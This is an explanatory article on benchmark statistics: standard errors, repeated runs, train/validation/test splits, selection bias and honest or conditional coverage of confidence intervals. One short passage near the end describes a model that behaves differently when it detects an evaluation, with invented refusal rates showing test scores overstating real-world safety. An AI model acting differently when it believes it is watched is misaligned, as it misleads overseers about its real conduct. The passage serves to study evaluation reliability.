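# Sample splitting and honest confidence intervals for AI benchmark scores after model selection

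## Benchmark scores, error bars and the data that shapes a model

Sample splitting is a statistical method that uses one part of the data to choose something and the other part to measure how well it works. In artificial intelligence, the data are usually the questions in a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, and the choice is which version of a model to publish. Developers often pick the version with the best benchmark score and then publish that same score, sometimes with an error bar. The usual formula for the error bar assumes that nobody looked at the scores before picking, which is not true in this case.

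### Items, scores and populations

A benchmark is a collection of items. An item is one question or task with its scoring rule, such as a multiple-choice question with an answer key or a programming problem with tests that the model's code must pass. In the simplest case, the model gets 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and its score is its pass rate, the share of items it passes. Benchmarks vary widely in size. HumanEval, a set of coding problems, has 164 items, while MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, has 14,042.

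Few people care about those 164 coding problems for their own sake. They want to know how well the model codes, and they use the problems as a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this explicit by treating a benchmark's items as random draws from a much larger, unseen pool, the item population. The pool is usually imaginary. The makers of *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks, describe their tasks as coming from a "hypothetical super-population" of such tasks. On this view a model has a true pass rate, the rate it would achieve over the whole population, and the benchmark score is an estimate of it. (Some readers want the rate on the fixed list of items instead, which calls for a different calculation.)

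### The standard error and the interval

Suppose a model's true pass rate is p and the benchmark has n items, each an independent draw from the population. The result on one item behaves like a coin that lands on 1 with probability p, and the variance of such a coin is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The square root of what remains is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true pass rate:

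SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The analyst does not know the true pass rate, p, and uses the measured score instead. At a pass rate of 70 percent, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points on a benchmark the size of HumanEval and about 0.4 points on one the size of MMLU. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

This formula includes two sources of randomness. One is the draw of items, which may happen to suit the model. The other is the model itself, since a language model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Miller works through a case in which the chance of passing an item ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the population of items. The draw of items then contributes a variance of 1/12 and the randomness of single attempts contributes 1/6. They add up to 1/4, which is p(1 − p) for a model that passes half the time. Asking every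 question twice and averaging the scores cuts the total by a third. Repeated attempts don't reduce the part due to the draw of items, which shrinks only with more items.

The textbook 95 percent confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which the average of many independent results approximately follows. The approximation fails badly with few items or with scores near 0 or 100 percent. For example, a model that passes 20 items out of 20 gets a standard error of zero and an interval with no width. Intervals such as the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson work better in these cases, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) packages both in a software library for AI evaluation.

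The "95 percent" describes the procedure that produces the interval. If we repeatedly drew a fresh set of items from the population and computed a new interval each time, coverage would be the share of intervals that contain the target quantity, here the true pass rate. A single published interval either contains that quantity or misses it, and the reader cannot tell which. Simulation is one way to check whether a procedure's coverage matches its stated level, because the programmer sets the true value. Chandrahas tests one of the library's methods on 200 synthetic data sets and counts how often the interval contains the value that generated them.

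Developers have been slow to adopt even the simple interval. Miller found error bars "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer benchmarks in 2024, and two years later Chandrahas writes that the dominant practice is still to report a single accuracy figure per model and declare the higher one better. Error bars matter even on large benchmarks. Chandrahas reanalysed a published table of nine models' MMLU scores and found that, after correcting for the number of comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking could be noise.

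When papers report intervals, they often use the textbook formula. *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026), for example, reports accuracies such as 0.520 ± 0.044, where the margin is 1.96 times the standard error from a common evaluation program, and cautions against basing strong significance claims on these intervals. The formula uses only the score and the number of items, so it does not account for the model's history or the other models its developer tried and dropped. A naive interval is one computed as if the reported model had been fixed before anyone saw the data.

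### How data shape a published system

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI was trained. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text. A shorter stage, midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and a third stage teaches the model to handle long documents. Post-training then turns this base model into a usable assistant. The model learns first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results.

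Developers use benchmark scores to guide this process from early on. Before the large run, the Olmo team trained small models on different data and used benchmark suites to choose the large model's training data. For midtraining, it made two parallel runs, merged the resulting models and ran evaluations "to decide on final checkpoints". A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. In the first step of post-training, the team tried four learning rates (settings for how strongly each example changes the model), then spent about twelve hours on evaluation, merging and confirming the checkpoint.

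The choice of checkpoint can visibly change the score. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) documents frequent fluctuations in task performance during pretraining, which make it hard to tell a better checkpoint from one that scored well by chance. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the "best checkpoint" as an estimate that depends on the data. In its experiments on mathematics, choosing by the quality of generated answers beat a rule that needs less compute, but the experiments did not settle whether either method improved on keeping the last checkpoint.

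After the weights are final, a developer can still reword the prompt, let the model reason for longer, change the format of the questions, or change the agent program, the software that gives a model tools and runs it in a loop until the task is done. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes running models on the same tasks in two formats, one with lettered options and one in which the model completes the text, and reporting the higher score. This rule comes from a published evaluation standard and applies to the rival model as well, so it isn't underhand, but it still means the format is chosen using scores on the same items that produce the reported number.

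The last decision is which version to submit. *Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan G and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a small Tamil-English model. The team released the checkpoint from step 700 of a final training run that lasted 1,029 steps. They had also trained an alternative that was better at chat than their first public version but worse at translating from English into Tamil, and they did not release it. A candidate is any version that could have been published, whether it differs in weights, prompt or agent program. Selection is any choice among candidates that depends on data, whether a person or an algorithm makes it.

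### Training on items and choosing by scores

Benchmark items can influence a reported score in two ways, which need different remedies. The first is that the model trains on the items, because their text or answers appear in the pretraining corpus or the post-training examples. The model can then answer them from memory. This exposure, which is part of what researchers call contamination, changes the model itself, so it can raise a score even when the model wasn't selected from a group of candidates.

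In the second, the developer scores several candidates on the items and keeps one. This doesn't change any candidate's true pass rate, and each score remains an ordinary noisy estimate of that rate. Selection does affect which estimates the public sees, and a top score may be highest partly by luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. Deleting every benchmark item from the training data would not remove this effect.

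A single test can have both problems. The Agaram model picked the expected tool on all 25 prompts of a tool-use test. Kumaresan and colleagues disclose alongside that result that they had used the same 25 prompts while selecting the checkpoint, and that the training data contains the formal descriptions of the tools. They conclude that they have no held-out estimate of how the model handles new tools. A perfect score on such a test is compatible with either very good or much weaker tool use, and an error bar would not help the reader tell which.

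### Twenty candidates and a thousand items

An artificial example isolates the second route. A team has 20 candidates, say five checkpoints with four prompts each, and a benchmark of 1,000 items. The items are independent random draws from their population, and none was used in training. Unknown to the team, every candidate has a true pass rate of exactly 70 percent, so any difference between their scores is noise.

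For a candidate that the team named before it saw any scores, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 2.8 points. In about 95 of 100 repetitions with fresh items, this candidate's score falls between 67.2 and 72.8 percent, and the interval around the score contains 70. The team must use the measured score in the formula, but this makes little difference, because a score of 67 percent would give a standard error of 1.49 points and a score of 73 percent would give 1.40.

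If the team scores all 20 candidates and reports the highest score with the same margin of plus or minus 2.8 points, the calculation for a single candidate can't be used to find how often that interval contains 70 percent, because it doesn't account for the other 19.

### Training, validation and test data

Machine learning developers have long split their data to keep such choices separate from the final measurement. They fit the model on training data, then use validation data, also called development data, to compare versions and choose settings or a stopping point. They use test data only to measure the resulting version. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes a simpler two-part split, in which developers may do anything with the training set and use the test set to rank the models.

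The people who write a language model benchmark are seldom the people who train the model, and the training data may include a large part of the public web, so nobody starts by dividing a single data set into three. The three roles still apply, and two of them matter most for benchmark items. The selection split is the data a developer uses to choose a candidate. The reporting split is the data the developer keeps out of training and selection and uses only to compute the published score and its interval.

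*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), a paper on models that write code to draw figures, follows this pattern. It sets aside 150 of its 1,095 items for choosing checkpoints and studying the model's behaviour, and scores the other 945 only after settling the checkpoint and the way of running it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, recommends a similar approach. It advises testers to adjust prompts and settings on separate items from those used for the final result, and calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in drawing out a model's abilities. As a starting point, it suggests a handful of items for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final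 evaluation.

Some developers set aside whole benchmarks for final evaluation. Ettinger and colleagues ran several benchmarks, including the reasoning collection BBH, on their base models only at release. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) similarly separates "held-in" benchmarks, monitored throughout training, from "held-out" ones, run once at the end. This keeps the benchmarks used for development choices separate from those used for reporting, but the final score then covers different tasks from the ones that guided those choices.

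A file's name does not reliably show whether its data is held out. *ALRA* (2026), a study of training small models to imitate larger ones, uses a benchmark's official test file for its final results unless that file is missing or has no usable public answers. In those cases, it uses the public "validation" file as the held-out set. This is legitimate as long as nobody has used that file to choose anything. Likewise, a file named "test" is no longer held out once a developer has used it to pick a checkpoint.

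The term "held-out" is incomplete unless it specifies what the data were held out of. In *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026), it means that the researchers did not inspect the final examples until they had frozen their choices. The paper adds that the underlying documents may still have been in the original model's pretraining corpus, so the data were held out of selection but possibly not out of training. An outside body can provide a stronger guarantee than a developer's promise. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government program that tests models on data they could not have been exposed to in advance.

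A test set's status can also change from one use to the next. For their main comparison of chat quality, Kumaresan and colleagues used 100 prompts that a person wrote after the training data were final, and they froze the candidate model before generating any replies. An AI judge preferred it to the earlier public version by a net 30 points, with a 95 percent interval from 14.5 to 45. The team later reused the prompts for further comparisons, which they label exploratory.

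## Which performance a reported interval is about

Even when data is kept out of training and selection, a score on it can be read as an estimate of different things. A developer who publishes "76 percent, plus or minus 8" could mean the model's pass rate on the items in the file, on all items of that kind, or on the work that customers bring. These rates can differ by many points, and a correct interval for one may be far too narrow for another.

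### Four quantities

Let μ(w, a) be the chance that candidate a passes item w on a single attempt. If items carry partial credit, μ is the expected score. Let â be the candidate the team chose.

Benchmark accuracy is the chosen candidate's expected score on the exact items in the benchmark, w₁ to wₙ:

B(â) = [ μ(w₁, â) + … + μ(wₙ, â) ] / n

A team can measure this as precisely as it likes by running the same items again and again.

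Generalized accuracy is the mean over the whole item population, P:

G(â) = mean of μ(W, â) over items W in P

This is the true pass rate from the previous section. Both names come from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as report AI 800-3.

Procedure performance describes a way of choosing. A tuning procedure takes a development sample D and returns a candidate, â(D), which then meets new items:

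θ = mean of μ(W, â(D)) over fresh samples D and new items W in P

When the list of candidates is finite, θ is the average of their generalized accuracies, weighted by how often the procedure would pick each one. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines θ for a tuner with a fixed budget, and its method, SIREN, estimates a procedure-level quantity. θ is the relevant figure for a company that plans to rerun the same tuning on new data for every customer. If nobody uses data to choose, the procedure always returns the same candidate and θ equals G.

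Performance in use changes both the tasks and the conditions:

U(â) = mean of μ_use(W, â) over tasks W in Q

Here Q is the pool of tasks users bring to the system, and μ_use is the system's chance of success in the setting where they run it.

All four differ in a small example. A team building a tax assistant has two prompts, and its item population is half short questions and half long ones. Prompt A has a 90 percent chance of passing each short question and a 50 percent chance of passing each long one. For prompt B, the chances are 60 and 72 percent. Their generalized accuracies are therefore 70 and 66 percent. The team scores both prompts on a selection split of 100 items, keeps A, which scores higher, and runs it on a reporting split of 100 new items. By chance, the reporting split has 60 short questions and 40 long ones, so A's benchmark accuracy on it is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50, or 74 percent.

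With only 100 items for choosing a prompt, the team's rule would pick A in about 72 percent of repetitions and B in the rest. Procedure performance is then 0.72 × 70 + 0.28 × 66, or 68.9 percent. The customers ask long questions 80 percent of the time, so prompt A passes 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50, or 58 percent, of their questions.

Suppose A scores 76 on the reporting split. The textbook interval runs from 67.6 to 84.4 percent. It contains 74, 70 and 68.9, but its lower end is almost ten points above 58. More items from the same population would narrow the interval but not move it closer to 58.

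### Running the same items again

Repeated runs affect benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy differently. Suppose a candidate attempts each of n items K times. Let V be the variance of μ across the population, a measure of how much items differ in difficulty for this candidate, and let R be the average variance of a single attempt at an item. The variance of the overall score depends on the target:

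around benchmark accuracy: R / (nK)

around generalized accuracy: V / n + R / (nK)

Extra attempts shrink R / (nK) and leave V / n alone. In the case from the previous section where the chance of passing ranges evenly from 0 to 1, V is 1/12 and R is 1/6. With 100 items, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Attempts per item | For these 100 items | For the item population |
|---|---|---|
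| 1 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

The right-hand column never falls below 2.9, however many times the team reruns the items. A team that instead found 300 items and attempted each once would reach 2.9 with 300 runs, compared with 10,000 in the bottom row of the table.

To get the standard error for the population, an analyst averages the K attempts at each item, takes the standard deviation of those n averages and divides by √n. The standard error for benchmark accuracy instead uses the variation among attempts within each item, so it requires at least two attempts per item. Treating all nK results as independent and computing √( p(1 − p) / (nK) ) gives an error that is somewhat too large for these exact items and too small for the population, because p(1 − p) equals V + R. With ten attempts at 100 items, this formula gives 1.6 points, half the correct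 population figure of 3.2. Miller warns against it for this reason.

The same split of the variance matters for selection. Suppose a team picks the best of several candidates on some items, then runs the winner again on those items. The new scores don't include any luck that helped the winner in the first runs, so they can support an honest interval for benchmark accuracy. They can't support one for generalized accuracy, because the winner may have won partly by suiting these particular items, and that advantage remains in the new runs.

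### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested these distinctions on simulated data and on 22 frontier language models, using GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). NIST's overview of the work, *New Report*, compares several ways of computing the intervals on GPQA-Diamond. When the target was benchmark accuracy, the textbook standard error gave intervals much wider than necessary because it counts differences between questions, which are fixed. When the target was generalized accuracy, the textbook intervals were valid but imprecise, and more trials per question improved them. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, in which case the data show which model does better on these questions but not which does better on questions like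 them.

The narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy came from generalized linear mixed models. A simple model of this kind gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and sets

log-odds of a pass = ability − difficulty

The difficulties follow a bell curve, and the analyst estimates its width from the results of all the language models together. Averaging the chance of passing over that curve gives generalized accuracy. The extra precision depends on the added assumptions, such as the shape of the curve. Keller and colleagues consider the approach more efficient when the statistical model fits the data well, and it offers some ways to check the fit.

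A fitted statistical model also separates V from R. A set of the tested models averaged roughly 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. That average does not show that results on the table problems were more consistent between attempts at the same question, and varied more between questions, than results on the logic task. An evaluator who wants to estimate generalized accuracy would therefore gain more from new questions on the table task, and relatively more from repeated attempts on the logic task.

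On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulty of questions for the 22 models was only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. A population of questions that people would call "expert-level" may therefore not be a population of questions that are hard for models.

### Intervals in published reports

A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same weights with different safeguards, contains several kinds of intervals.

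On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks for agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent over 990 trials and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent over 660. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. Its description of the test includes no formula, but treating all trials as independent gives 1.6 points for Fable 5.1 and 1.9 for Mythos 5.1, which agrees with the published range. If Anthropic calculated it this way, the figure is slightly too large as a standard error for these 66 tasks. It would be right for a wider population of tasks only if all the tasks were about equally hard for the model. If the model's success rates on the tasks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the sampling of tasks alone would contribute a standard error of 3.6 points.

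The card's next entry, Terminal-Bench-Science, has 70 tasks from scientific research. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent over 700 trials. Pooling the trials would again give a standard error of 1.9 points, but Anthropic reports 3.5 to 4.5. It explains that most of the uncertainty comes from tasks, because a given model solves two thirds of them either at least 80 percent or at most 20 percent of the time. This is the reasoning for generalized accuracy. The two neighbouring entries therefore appear to use "standard error" for different quantities.

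The smaller figure is legitimate when Anthropic compares its Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores with those on the public leaderboard to see whether the two set-ups agree. Both sets of scores come from the same 66 tasks, so differences between tasks are irrelevant to that comparison. Those differences matter when a reader wants to know how well the model would do on other command-line work.

Anthropic's intervals for ProgramBench are easier to interpret. In this benchmark, an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled file and documentation. Anthropic computed 95 percent bands to compare single agents with teams "from the score variance across tasks", as generalized accuracy requires. However, Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests, so the bands apply only to tasks with reasonably stable tests.

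For the Legal Agent Benchmark, the card reports 19.09 percent "(± 0.92, n=5)" on 1,235 tasks. The 5 evidently counts runs, but the notation doesn't show whether 0.92 is a standard error, a 95 percent margin or the spread of the five results, so readers can't tell which performance the interval is about. If 0.92 is the spread, it applies only to these tasks.

Most benchmarks have only a hypothetical population of items, but BenchCAD, a test of writing code for mechanical parts, has a real one of 17,900 published items. Anthropic scored a random 1,000 of them, so generalized accuracy could refer to the mean score on all 17,900, which anyone with enough computing power could check.

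The card gives more detail about which candidate Anthropic tested than about how Anthropic chose it. All the capability results come from the final snapshot of the model, normally at maximum reasoning effort. This fixed rule prevents Anthropic from picking the best effort setting for each benchmark, but it doesn't show whether benchmark scores helped decide which snapshot became final. On FrontierCode, a set of 150 software tasks, Anthropic departs from the rule and reports Fable 5.1's peak score, 63.6 percent at medium effort. It explains the drop at higher settings and plots the scores for all settings, so readers can see the choice. But the result has no interval, and the textbook formula would not account for picking the best of several settings on the same tasks.

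Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reports a different kind of number for GDPval-AA, a test of office work. AI judges compare pairs of submissions, and the company converts their preferences into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 1,853 and Claude Opus 5 at 1,824, with overlapping confidence intervals. For the current version, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies intervals from the "sandwich estimator", a formula meant to give usable standard errors even when the fitted rating model is only approximately right. These intervals are for a model's rating relative to the others, based on these judges' preferences on 220 tasks. To also include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, the calculation has to allow for the fact that many comparisons concern the same task, and it isn't clear from the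 estimator's name whether it does.

The effort setting is also part of the candidate. Fable 5.1 scored from 58 to 66 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, depending on the setting. An interval for the model at maximum effort therefore does not apply to a customer who runs it at low effort to save money.

Evaluators sometimes choose items based on how models scored on them. For its current index, Artificial Analysis uses 40 of the 70 physics problems in the CritPt v2 benchmark. It removed the 30 that seven frontier models each solved on all five attempts. This keeps the test useful for comparing strong models, but it also changes the population to problems that at least one of those models failed at least once. A score on these problems is therefore weak evidence of performance on physics problems in general.

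Miller examined Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, an early example of a developer publishing intervals, and found errors in both directions. Meta applied the formula for pass-or-fail results to scores with partial credit as well, which tends to make intervals too wide. For example, if a model earned half marks on every item, its scores would have no variance, but the formula would give the largest variance it can produce. Miller judged the intervals likely too narrow on reading tests, where several questions share a passage.

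### What the guidance asks for

Miller's recommendations are mostly about generalized accuracy. He asks developers to publish the number of questions and to put the standard error in parentheses beneath each score. He also recommends that they calculate in advance whether a benchmark has enough questions to detect the difference they care about, and that they use clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups. For models that answer without written reasoning, he suggests scoring the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which removes the randomness of single attempts.

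He advises against the similar-looking step of lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. On a true-or-false test, a model at temperature zero always gives the answer it considers likelier. If its chances of passing each question had been spread evenly between 0 and 1, they all become 0 or 1, and V rises from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeated runs would agree perfectly, so an evaluator who measured uncertainty only by the spread between runs would report none, even though the uncertainty about the population had grown. Lowering the temperature also means testing a different candidate from the one people will use.

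When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends an interval for the difference. Suppose they score 70 and 76 percent, each with a standard error of 2 points. Their 95 percent intervals overlap. But if their scores across questions have a correlation of 0.5, because both models find the same questions hard, the standard error of the difference is

√( 2² + 2² − 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 ) = 2

and the interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 10 points, clear of zero. Overlapping intervals like those for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are therefore weak evidence that two models are equal. None of Miller's five main recommendations concerns how the developer chose the model.

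Official guidance has begun to cover some of this. In January 2026 NIST released a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, for public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary practices for developers, buyers and outside testers. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft counts both the sampling of items and the randomness of answers as sources of variation. It also cautions that the analysis may miss variation from the prompt format or task environment, suggests publishing results for each item, and asks evaluators to qualify their claims.

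The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science goes further on selection. It recommends that evaluators use separate data for tuning and for the final result, and that they record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they kept the final one. It also recommends defining beforehand what the evaluation is meant to measure, running several trials per item and reporting uncertainty, for example with a standard error or confidence interval. Interpretation of results is outside its scope. An evaluator could follow all this advice and still publish a plus-or-minus figure without adding the one sentence needed to state whether it concerns the benchmark's own items or a wider population.

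### From the test to real use

A random split draws both halves from one pool of items, and the developer normally runs both halves in the same way. If the pool differs from what users bring, both halves differ from it equally. In the tax example, the gap between generalized accuracy and performance in use would be the same 12 points on any random part of the benchmark, so comparing the selection split with the reporting split can't reveal it.

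A team that knows its customers' mix of tasks can correct for it by computing the pass rate separately for short and long questions in the reporting split and weighting the results 20 to 80. The estimate then centres on 58 percent, but because it depends mostly on the 40 long questions, its 95 percent margin grows from about 8 points to 12.5. The correction works only for differences the team has labelled. If customers' long questions are harder than the benchmark's long questions, the weighted estimate will still be too high.

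A score depends on the test conditions as well as the tasks. Anthropic scored Claude Mythos 5 at 67.1 percent on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning over historical US Treasury documents, when it supplied the documents as extracted text. Databricks, which developed the test, had Claude Fable 5 read the documents as images and reported 57.9 percent. Anthropic notes that scores on this test are highly sensitive to the set-up. A narrow interval around 67 percent would mislead a buyer whose archive consists of scanned pages.

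An average score leaves out some of what users need to know. The Princeton researchers ran 14 models through more than 500 benchmark runs and found that agents often coped with technical faults, such as a service timing out, but could fail when someone worded a request differently. Two agents with 70 percent accuracy can also be very different to work with. If an agent always fails on the same kinds of task, its owner can route those tasks elsewhere, which isn't possible when it fails on different tasks each time. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

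The model may also behave differently during a test. The International Network warns that behaviour can shift when something in the input suggests an evaluation, and that such cues are unlikely in ordinary use. Evaluators can search the model's written output for remarks about being tested, and the Network asks them to report any they find, but a model may respond to the cues without mentioning them.

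A split helps little here, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests that it classifies as likely tests and 90 percent of those that it does not. It classifies 80 percent of benchmark items and 5 percent of real conversations as likely tests. Its expected benchmark score is 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 90, or 96.4 percent, while its refusal rate in use is 90.4 percent. An untouched reporting split of 5,000 items would typically give an interval from about 95.9 to 96.9 percent, and adding another 5,000 items of the same kind would only narrow it around 96.4.

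## What honest coverage means when the data chose the model

Suppose a developer wants a 95 percent interval for generalized accuracy, the chosen model's pass rate over the whole item population. There is little doubt about what 95 percent coverage means if the developer named the model in advance, but statisticians disagree about which guarantee to require if the developer used the data to choose it. They call an interval that meets its guarantee "honest", a word that also has two technical meanings.

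### Two meanings of "honest"

The older meaning is about coverage. An interval is honest in this sense if its coverage is at least the stated level in the worst case over all the distributions the analyst allows. Rinaldo, Wasserman and colleagues (2016), in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference*, credit the term to a 1989 paper by Li and extend the worst case to the way the analyst chose the model. Translated from their regression setting to benchmarks, the requirement for large samples is

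smallest value of Pr( G(â) ∈ C ), over all selection rules and all allowed distributions ≥ 1 − α

Here G(â) is the chosen candidate's generalized accuracy, C is the interval, and α is the permitted miss rate, which is 0.05 for a 95 percent interval. The guarantee covers every selection rule because real analysts plot the data, drop outliers, try transformations and compare several models before choosing one. A guarantee for only one simple rule would leave "room for unconscious biases to enter".

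The textbook interval fails the worst-case standard even without selection. A model with a true pass rate of 98 percent has a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of passing every item on a 50-item benchmark. When it does, the interval shrinks to the single point 100 percent and misses the true rate, so coverage is only about 64 percent. With 1,000 items the interval works well for this model, but a model with a true pass rate of 99.9 percent now gets a perfect score 37 percent of the time. Coverage approaches 95 percent as the benchmark grows for any fixed pass rate strictly between 0 and 100 percent, but at every benchmark size some pass rates have coverage close to zero. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation, keeps at least 95 percent coverage at every pass rate and benchmark size, provided the team fixed the model in advance.

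In *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, Athey and Imbens (2015) look for subgroups of people who respond differently to a treatment in experiments such as drug trials. Their algorithm grows a tree that divides people into subgroups by their characteristics. They call a model "honest" if it does not use the same information to choose its structure, here the subgroups, and to estimate the effects within that structure. They build the tree with one part of the sample and estimate the effect in each branch with another. They call the conventional approach, which uses the same data for both, "adaptive".

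An example in their paper shows how the adaptive approach can bias estimates. An algorithm compares two groups, L and R, and separates them only if the average outcome in L exceeds the average in R by more than a threshold. The difference in sample averages is an unbiased estimate of the true difference across all samples, but it tends to be too large in the samples where the algorithm separated the groups, because only a large difference triggers the separation. Re-estimating on fresh data removes this bias but leaves a smaller sample both for deciding whether to separate the groups and for estimating the difference. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) uses "sample splitting" and "honest" estimation as names for the same thing.

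Honest estimation, applied to a candidate model instead of a tree, means choosing the candidate on a selection split and computing its interval on a reporting split. This helps give honest coverage because the team chooses the candidate before using the reporting split, so that data is fresh. An interval that is valid for every fixed candidate is therefore also valid for the chosen one, whatever rule the team used to choose it.

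Splitting removes the effect of selection, but the interval will still be inaccurate if its formula is bad. A team that splits correctly and then applies the textbook formula to 50 reporting items will get 64 percent coverage for a model with a true pass rate of 98 percent. An interval can also have honest coverage without a split if it is wide enough to allow for every choice the team might have made. When Rinaldo and colleagues surveyed the field, sample splitting and such "uniform" methods were the only approaches they knew of that achieved honest coverage in large samples.

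A confidence interval for a benchmark score is honest if its coverage, after accounting for model selection, is at least the stated level, whatever the candidates' true performances are.

### Coverage on average and coverage for the winner

Selection makes the target itself random. With one draw of items the developer's rule picks candidate A, and the interval has to contain A's pass rate. With another draw it picks B, and the interval has to contain B's. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, distinguish two guarantees for this situation. Unconditional coverage counts all repetitions together:

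Pr( G(â) ∈ C ) ≥ 1 − α

Conditional coverage counts only the repetitions in which a particular candidate won, and makes the same demand for each candidate a that the rule can choose:

Pr( G(â) ∈ C | â = a ) ≥ 1 − α, for every a

In both cases the candidates' true pass rates stay fixed and only the data vary from one repetition to the next.

Conditional coverage implies unconditional coverage. To prove it, sort the repetitions by winner. Candidate a wins in a share Pr(â = a) of them, and these shares add up to 1. Overall coverage is the average of the conditional coverages, weighted by the shares:

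Pr( G(â) ∈ C ) = Σₐ Pr( G(â) ∈ C | â = a ) × Pr( â = a )

≥ Σₐ (1 − α) × Pr( â = a ) = 1 − α

Unconditional coverage does not imply conditional coverage. Suppose model A wins 90 percent of the time and its interval then has 99 percent coverage, while model B wins 10 percent of the time and its interval then has 60 percent coverage. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 60, or 95.1 percent. The procedure meets the 95 percent unconditional standard, even though the interval misses the true score 40 percent of the time when B wins.

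### What happens to a winner's interval

Neufeld and colleagues measured both kinds of coverage by simulation. In their first test, 100 candidates each receive one score, equal to a true value plus normally distributed noise with a standard error of 1. Ninety-nine candidates have a true value of 0, and the researchers varied the true value of the other, generating 2,000 data sets for each setting. The candidate with the highest score wins and gets the classical 90 percent interval, which is the naive interval for this problem.

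| True lead of the best candidate | Coverage of the naive 90 percent interval |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85% |
| 3.5 standard errors | 77.9% |
| 7 standard errors | 88.8% |

In the first row, every true value is 0, so the interval contains 0 only if the top score, and therefore every one of the 100 scores, is below 1.645. Each score has a 95 percent chance of being below 1.645, and 0.95¹⁰⁰ is 0.6 percent, which matches the simulated figure to within simulation error. In the bottom row, the best candidate almost always wins, so the data hardly affect the choice and ignoring the choice does little harm.

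For a model with a 70 percent pass rate on 1,000 items, a lead of 7 standard errors is about 10 percentage points, and a lead of 3.5 is about 5. A developer choosing among neighbouring checkpoints or reworded prompts may well face smaller gaps. The naive interval is therefore least reliable when candidates are hard to tell apart, which is when developers rely on benchmark scores most.

In the second test, one candidate has a true value of 4 and the rest have 0. The researchers added Bonferroni intervals, which are wide enough that, with 90 percent probability, every interval contains its candidate's true value.

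| Data sets counted | Naive | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.2% | 98.3% |
| Those in which the best candidate won | 93.6% | 100% |
| Those in which another candidate won | 0% | 81.1% |

Bonferroni intervals comfortably meet the unconditional standard but fail the conditional one. A candidate with a true value of 0 can beat one with a true value of 4 only with an extraordinarily lucky score, and sometimes that score is so high that even a Bonferroni interval misses the true value. When the weaker candidate won, the naive interval never contained its true value. When the best candidate won, the naive interval contained the true value slightly more often than the stated 90 percent, because many of the scores low enough to cause a miss also made that candidate lose.

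The figures also imply that the wrong candidate won in about 9 percent of data sets. At that rate, Bonferroni's overall coverage would be 0.91 × 100 + 0.09 × 81.1, or 98.3 percent, as in the table. Those data sets are too few to pull overall coverage below 90 percent.

### Which guarantee to demand

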